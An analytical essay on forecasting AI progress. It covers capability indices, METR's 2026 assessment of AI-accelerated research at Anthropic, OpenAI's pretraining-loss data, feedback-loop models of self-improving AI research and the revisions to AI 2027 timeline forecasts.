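This forecasting record contains less independent evidence than it appears to, because many of the forecasts were too low for the same reason. Reasoning models unexpectedly raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks at the same time. If progress unexpectedly slows next, forecasters who have learned to extrapolate the steepest recent trend will all forecast too high.

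### One index and many abilities

Employers could not have used even an accurate forecast of the ECI to work out which jobs AI could do. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design and data analysis, and judged whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

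Much of that rise came at the end. The same announcement reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which held the previous ECI record of 169, completed about 21% of the projects. That share then doubled as the index rose five points, about four months of progress at the recent rate.

Steady improvement could have produced most of this apparent jump. The odds of success were 1 to 39 in October 2025 and about 1 to 1.4 a year later, while the best ECI score rose by 24 points. If each point multiplied the odds by the same amount, about 1.15, five points would double them, raising a model's success rate from 21% to 35%, for example. The success rate on any single task tends to follow this S-shaped path, changing little at first, then rising rapidly, then levelling off near 100%.

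In October 2025 a forecaster would have had only one result, near the bottom of that path, and no way to estimate how steep the path was. Even if the forecaster had known the steepness, a small error in predicting the ECI would have changed the forecast a lot. Missing the ECI by five points, roughly as simple extrapolation did, would have lowered the forecast from 41% to about 26%.

Individual abilities can also differ widely at any one time. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. All three are part of the same research process, and a single index of ability is almost no help in predicting which will delay it.

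## AI systems speeding up AI research in 2026

Until late 2026, nobody outside the AI companies could tell how strongly AI progress was feeding back into further progress. Benchmark scores measure how good models are but not why they are improving, and the companies kept most of the data on their research private. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data, and OpenAI published its pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Progress has sped up in both records, but it is much harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused.

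### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), gives the rates as about 15 points a year before and 29 since.

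METR's overall judgment is more cautious than the index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

In August Anthropic had suggested a milder explanation, that new tools and evaluation methods had caused a single jump in scores. METR tested this by fitting two trends to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models, one with a lasting increase in the growth rate and one with a jump followed by growth at the old rate. 新智元 reports that METR then compared both trends with the scores of four later models. The trend with the lasting increase was off by 1.9 points and the one with the single jump by 3.9. The lasting increase also did better in 81% of resampled versions of the data.

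That is moderately good evidence, but the test covered only four models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suspects that some of the unreleased models are versions of public ones, which would make the four results less independent. The user also redrew METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This curve also fits the scores quite well, and METR's test didn't rule it out because the test only covered a jump with no change in the growth rate.

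Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone using only public models would have seen the acceleration later, and it would have looked weaker.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The computing power used to train models grew more slowly after October 2025 than before, so METR ruled it out as the reason scores rose faster. This left faster research as the explanation. METR then estimated how much each input to research had contributed, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, though it considers this figure very uncertain. 新智元 reports that the rest came from additional researchers and more computing power for running models.

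If the pace has risen by 90% and AI caused 80% of that, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. It did so mainly by assisting people. One researcher told METR that the time from idea to running the experiment had fallen by 80%, and that only ideas and computing power now limited the work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

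labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. With research compute fixed, doubling progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, doubling labour is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the extra labour came from hiring, so AI's share of the gain is below half.

Which share matters depends on the question. Feedback strength, E, is defined with other inputs fixed, so extra computing power that Anthropic paid for shouldn't count towards it. But if AI's help made the purchase worthwhile, AI indirectly caused some of that gain. Someone forecasting the actual pace would want to include that indirect contribution, along with the chance that Anthropic can't keep buying computing power at the same rate.

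A more basic objection is that Anthropic was catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor only in late 2025, so reasoning training might explain its acceleration too. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, because agents then were not good enough.

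METR's test against a single jump doesn't rule out this objection, because late adoption of reasoning training could also produce a lasting increase in the growth rate. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew during the following year. Industry-wide figures also partly support the objection. The best public ECI score rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026, compared with about 15 implied by the trend since 2024. That is a speed-up of about 1.3, lower than Anthropic's 1.9, as we would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. But the comparison uses only two scores and leaves out unreleased models.

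### What readers can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can't recalculate AI's 80% share, although they can redraw the AECI chart.

Outsiders also can't properly check METR's finding on bottlenecks because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. According to 新智元, Anthropic also redacted a table of forecast scores for its future models. Publishing the table would have let outsiders compare the forecasts with the results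 within months.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to take much of the assessment on trust.

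Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 is effectively the same as 2, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a much lower figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

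### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models on parts of its codebase that they had not seen in training. This measure avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, because a model can't reach the top of the scale by solving every task. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

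Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data published by OpenAI in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, by contrast, steady growth in computing power should reduce loss by a little less each year.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automating research with AI. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

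Public information supports OpenAI's explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The old rate was therefore unusually slow, and the sevenfold figure compares a recovery with a period of stagnation. If loss fell from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in late 2026, it fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is two to three times that, which is still a big acceleration but much smaller than sevenfold.

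The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the newer models look worse and could hide progress before 2026. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that the test set is small. It also doesn't know the lowest loss that any model could achieve, and as models approach that limit, small reductions may reflect large gains in ability.

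Loss also leaves out everything that companies do to a model after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve, and compared loss with AECI scores for several models. The table gives his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

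| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. A forecaster who watched only loss would have thought OpenAI made little progress for much of 2024 and 2025.

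Even an accurate forecast of loss would not show what the models will be able to do. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear in advance that abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear once loss fell below 0.8. He expects more such abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. At the new rate, loss takes about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, compared with almost three years at the old rate. A developer might therefore know roughly when to expect an important change in its models without knowing what to test for.

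Pachocki also thinks that AI could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. He is cautious mainly because pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Mathematicians can accept a proof once someone has checked it, but researchers have to test a new training method on a large model, which takes time and computing power.

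### Evidence that the feedback is weaker

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of research, it should be able to make some measurable improvements by itself. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, and most of that time goes into ideas that fail.

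METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement distinguishable from random noise. METR used the results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI is better value than a person. Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

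This is good evidence that those models were poor substitutes for skilled researchers working on a highly optimised problem. But Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and they had newer models. A company in a race may also be willing to pay more to get an improvement sooner. 4o4-ai summarises further difficulties from METR's work that could bias the comparison in either direction: the models may have seen useful ideas in their training data, the public record leaves out failed attempts, and the contest uses a model far smaller than commercial ones.

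Productivity figures from inside Anthropic look much more impressive. In the spring of 2025, staff estimated that AI made them 1.3 to 1.4 times as productive. The estimate rose to about 5 times with Mythos 5 in June 2026 and 12 times with an unreleased model in October. METR treats these numbers as very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls that people answered quickly, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. When METR (2026) published its own survey of AI use in May, it warned that people have trouble answering complicated numerical questions accurately. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic that month for its use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

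Records of code are more objective but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the increase is still meaningful. He calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple model of this kind, eight times as much code multiplies total output by √8, or 2.8, if coding makes up half the work, but only by 1.7 if it makes up a quarter.

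*My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Progress speeds up less because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of progress. On these estimates, making engineering 1% faster makes progress 0.3% to 0.4% faster, so engineering would have to be about four to six times as fast for AI to speed up progress by 1.7 times. That is well below the 12 times that staff reported, but above the threefold gain that one researcher estimated in an interview with METR. METR's conclusion is therefore plausible without taking the polls literally, though it still requires a very large gain in productivity.

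Naam found a gap between benchmarks and real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, which is another reason for doubt. If most research is as messy as those tasks, faster growth in the AECI could greatly exaggerate how much AI is speeding up AI research.

METR accepts part of this criticism. Its estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and it says the AECI's focus on such tasks may have led it to overestimate the acceleration. But AI can speed up research without completing long tasks alone. If it does most of the coding for an experiment in a tenth of the time, the researcher can save time even if someone has to correct the result. Naam also relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data, so his figures don't directly contradict METR's. They are stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do all research alone than against the claim that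 it already helps a lot.

### What forecasters expected

Few forecasters expected AI to speed up research this much in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times, which was fairly typical of the specialists who expected only a small effect. METR's staff also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements tend to get harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing power.

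The speed-up surprised even the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers considered aggressive. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate implied a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI. The most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November at less than 4%. They also calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

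*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January revision, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. That reasoning was sensible, and a slowdown could still come in 2027, but there was no sign of one at Anthropic by October 2026. The forecast failed because it was based on one source of growth running out, and another had become stronger in the meantime.

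These errors may be smaller than they look. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24. Greenblatt's forecast would then have been right. The forecasters are comparing their predictions with a very uncertain estimate that they can't check. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, because people at the AI companies had been describing this acceleration for some time.

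### The view from October 2025

Extending past trends in October 2025 would have produced very different errors depending on the measure. The table compares the old and new rates, and the last column shows how late the forecast date would have been for the level models reached by autumn 2026.

| Measure | Old yearly change | New yearly change | Delay in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public ECI score | +15 | +20 | about 4 months |
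| Anthropic's AECI score | +15 | +29 | 11 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | −0.022 | −0.156 from February 2026 | about 4.5 years |

The AECI forecast would have been 14 points too low after a year. Starting the comparison in October 2025 makes the forecast look especially bad, because METR used the later scores to date the change in Anthropic's growth rate to that month. The forecast for loss was the least accurate because the old rate came from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. The industry-wide forecast was the most accurate, partly because a slow year at one company matters less when another is ahead.

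In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, a forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, and the size of past errors is a reasonable guide to the size of future ones. But if AI's contribution to AI research is growing, past growth comes from a time when this feedback was weaker, so extending the trend gives a forecast that is too low on average. More years of old data make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias, because they don't show how much AI would later help.

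Updating the forecast every year helps less than one might expect. Suppose a technology has been improving by one unit a year, and feedback then doubles its pace each year. The table compares its progress with two forecasts, one based on the original rate and the other on the previous year's progress.

| Year | Actual progress | Forecast from the original rate | Forecast from the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
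| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1 | 2.9 |

From the second year, the forecaster who updates expects only half of the progress that happens. Because the errors are all underestimates, a forecaster could correct for them by also extrapolating the change in the growth rate. But this risks overestimating progress if the feedback weakens, as happened with von Foerster's formula for population, which went badly wrong.

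It isn't yet clear that AI needs such a correction. METR's fit to the AECI has a single increase in the growth rate followed by a straight line, whereas feedback that kept growing should make the line bend upwards. If AI's contribution grew during the year while the overall pace stayed the same, other sources of progress must have weakened. Or the pace may still be rising, but too few models have come out since October 2025 to show it. METR's summary mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further. Neither possibility would show that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic was also adding researchers and computing power.

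## Models that forecast when AI will automate AI research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines could accelerate their own improvement. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Good's argument gives a reason to expect feedback but doesn't show how strong it would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better than itself, and each later gain is half the previous one. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues point out that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop depends on something that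 a cleverer machine can't supply.

### From better algorithms to better research

In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, because the same computing power trains a better system. More capable AI then helps researchers find further algorithms. Existing algorithms also affect the search directly, since they give researchers something to build on but use up the easiest ideas. The feedback strength is the sum of the two routes:

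E = e₁ + e₂ × e₃

Here e₁ is the elasticity of new algorithmic progress to existing algorithms, e₂ is the elasticity of capability to algorithms, and e₃ is the elasticity of new algorithmic progress to capability. E could rise above one when AI only assists people, and it could still be below one if AI replaces them entirely.

Bottlenecks can make these elasticities fall as AI improves. If AI does 80% of research tasks almost instantly but people have to do the rest, research goes five times as fast, and making AI faster at its tasks speeds up research very little. Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

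Uneven help from AI could also cause a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Another tenfold improvement cuts the remainder by only about 8%, because the other process now uses nearly all of it. E could be above one at the start of the spurt and well below one by the end. A forecaster who saw only the start might mistake it for the beginning of an explosion.

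Revenue from better AI can remove some bottlenecks by paying for more chips and data, which make AI better again. With these economic loops, growth can accelerate even if the loop through algorithms is too weak to cause acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their numerical estimate, partly because these loops are slower.

### The 15% threshold

For that estimate, they rearrange the condition into three factors, whose product exceeds one exactly when E does:

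(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at one. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The product is then above one if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. At that threshold, one extra point would eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would add roughly one more point.

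The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly the same period Anthropic's staff went from little measurable benefit from AI to an estimated fourfold increase in productivity, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt's much lower estimate of 1.6 times, which would make the gain 3% per point.

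The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year, partly because the estimates cover different stages of training. If research effort triples each year, they imply a threshold from about 40% down to 7%. At the lower end, a gain of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

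Multiplying uncertain factors makes this problem worse. Suppose the best estimate of the product is exactly one, and each of the three factors is known to within 30%. If all three are 30% lower than estimated, the true product is about 0.34 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If all three are 30% higher, it is about 2.2 (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). Independent errors would partly cancel, but if 30% is the typical error in each factor, the typical range for the product is still about 0.63 to 1.6. In the earlier comparison of dates for different values of E, that range includes both an explosion within years and a long slowdown.

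METR's later assessment of Anthropic allows a rough check on the 9%. Anthropic's index used to rise by 15 points a year, and tripling algorithmic efficiency each year would have supplied about seven of them. If AI then made overall progress 1.7 times as fast by improving algorithms, it must have made algorithmic progress about 2.5 times as fast. The index rose by about 29 points in the following year, so algorithmic progress sped up by an average of roughly 3% per point. Even if the whole speedup came with the last ten points, it would be only 9 or 10% per point.

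This suggests that AI can nearly double the pace of research without the acceleration sustaining itself. But the calculation assumes that progress is proportional to research effort. If extra effort has diminishing returns, AI must have added more effort to produce the same speed-up, and the gain per point would be higher.

### Why the threshold can be hard to see

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold in a way that resembles the multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction:

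R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI if R is above one, and its effect fades if R is below one. A company could therefore raise R above one by getting better at checking and using AI's results, even without a sudden increase in its models' capabilities.

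Crossing the threshold might produce no noticeable change. In Burtsev's scenarios, an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. At the scenarios' starting pace and difficulty, with R at 1.1, a small lead would grow by about 0.8% a year and take nearly 90 years to double. More research effort would speed this up, but because of the six-month delay, doubling would still take 3.6 years even with unlimited effort.

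The table shows Burtsev's scenarios, with the highest value of R calculated from the formula. Human-level AI and superintelligence are arbitrary points on the paper's capability scale.

| Strength of feedback | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74 |
| Just above the threshold | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
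| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

A field with no feedback but twice the basic rate of research would reach human-level AI in 12 years, almost the same time as in the third scenario, but would take 48 years to reach superintelligence instead of 25. The date of the first milestone is therefore not enough to tell which path a field is on, and fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that R is above one.

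These scenarios are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year starting point to fit surveys of experts, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ well enough to choose between the rows. The model does suggest measuring how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

Measuring R at one company might not be enough. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Their combined R is 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

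Burtsev's model also connects feedback with discrete breakthroughs. In the scenarios, R eventually falls below one because the field approaches the limit of its current methods. A new discovery could raise that limit and start another period of acceleration. Forecasting when that period would start requires predicting the discovery as well as measuring the feedback.

### AI 2027 and its successors

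The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the timelines model behind the scenario gave December 2028. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters did.

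The group's next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, has 33 parameters. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model then forecasts how quickly AI would become superintelligent by adding research taste, the ability to choose good experiments.

The original version estimated the date of an automated coder from METR's time horizon. That date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Suppose an automated coder needs ten more doublings and the next takes five months. If they all take equally long, the wait is 50 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it falls to 33 months, and if each takes 10% more, it rises to 80. In the full model, this assumption alone could move the date from 2028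 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

Critics of *AI 2027* objected that little evidence supported ever-faster doublings, and that even a year-long horizon might not mean AI could do a researcher's job. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism. It says the method has huge weaknesses because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need and people disagree about doublings. The update adds two alternative methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

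The simplest version of the programming method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input.

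| Inputs, counting from August 2026 | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| 32-fold speed-up needed instead of 20-fold | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | early 2030 |
| AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast today | spring 2030 |

Uncertainty about the exact speed-up needed has little effect on the forecast, because the gain grows so fast. The other two inputs matter more, and both come largely from staff surveys and the forecasters' judgment. The 1.04 figure is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on a METR study whose authors thought it was biased downward.

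All three of the group's methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams with different data, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same assumptions about future growth in computing power and algorithms. The group admits it may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

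### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR built his simpler model partly because he distrusted the effect of the time-horizon assumption. Its central equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so automating half of all tasks doubles the human labour available for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder.

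The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and efficiency grow, but never quite reaches 100%. Kwa assumed f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. He ran the model with many combinations of inputs, and the median date for 99% automation was 2032.

With staff and computing power fixed, the feedback strength in this model is

E = 1 − β + α × v × f

where v measures how quickly gains in capability turn into automation. In Kwa's ranges, β is at least 0.3, α is at most 0.35 and v is at most 0.67, so E never exceeds 0.94. The model therefore predicts nearly complete automation of AI research without any self-sustaining acceleration. The growth comes partly from outside inputs, since Kwa assumes that until 2029 the number of researchers doubles every year and computing power grows 2.6-fold.

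Slower automation and a higher β delay the date the most, but even very large uncertainty about the speed of automation changes it by only a few years. Starting from 37.5% automation, the fastest value of v requires efficiency multiplied by computing power to grow about 2,000-fold, and the slowest requires about 2 billion-fold growth. At the model's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, this would take three years for the fastest value and a little over eight for the slowest. The full model's results differ somewhat because growth rates change.

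Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That seems too strong. His parameter ranges were mostly educated guesses, and simulations drawn from them can't account for the chance that the model's equation is wrong. Kwa also notes that he probably can't test the model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. He puts little weight on the exact dates, though, and several of his assumptions were deliberately conservative.

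The AI Futures forecasters roughly adjust for this kind of error. Brendan Halstead's version of their model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

### How the forecasts have changed

*AI 2027* has done fairly well so far, though progress was somewhat slower than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. By August 2026 the group's range was 70–90%. The scenario was roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, but wrong that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026. The forecasters graded their own work, although they published the individual predictions.

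The dates have been much less stable. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes gradual changes up to January. Kokotajlo then moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, 2026).

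In August, Lifland thought his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the original model's December 2028. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a more advanced milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%.

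A single report moved Kokotajlo's date about a year earlier, even though Anthropic had redacted some of its key findings. Revising a forecast in response to important evidence is reasonable, and these forecasters are unusually open about their revisions. Still, the change shows that their medians were a poor basis for firm plans. It isn't evidence that their ranges were badly calibrated, because the earlier ranges already included 2027.

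Other specialists moved in the same direction but disagreed about how far. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. In November 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

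Another year of data should on average narrow the range of dates forecast for an automated coder, but it could easily widen the range, according to one of the modellers at the AI Futures Project. If progress is slower than forecast, the expected date moves into a period when computing power and staff grow more slowly, so the possible dates spread over more years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *From AGI to ASI* that when growth accelerates, uncertainty can become so large that a median is of little use for making decisions.

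### Capability and its effects

A good forecast of when AI will automate AI research may be a poor forecast of when it will transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the research loop to accelerate. AI might become superhuman at tasks that a computer can check, such as making training code faster, while improving much more slowly at work with unclear goals. But narrow progress could also raise broad capability, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from very little data.

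A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, shows how large the gap can be. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Their reports about the past are harder to dismiss than their forecasts, which may be poor.

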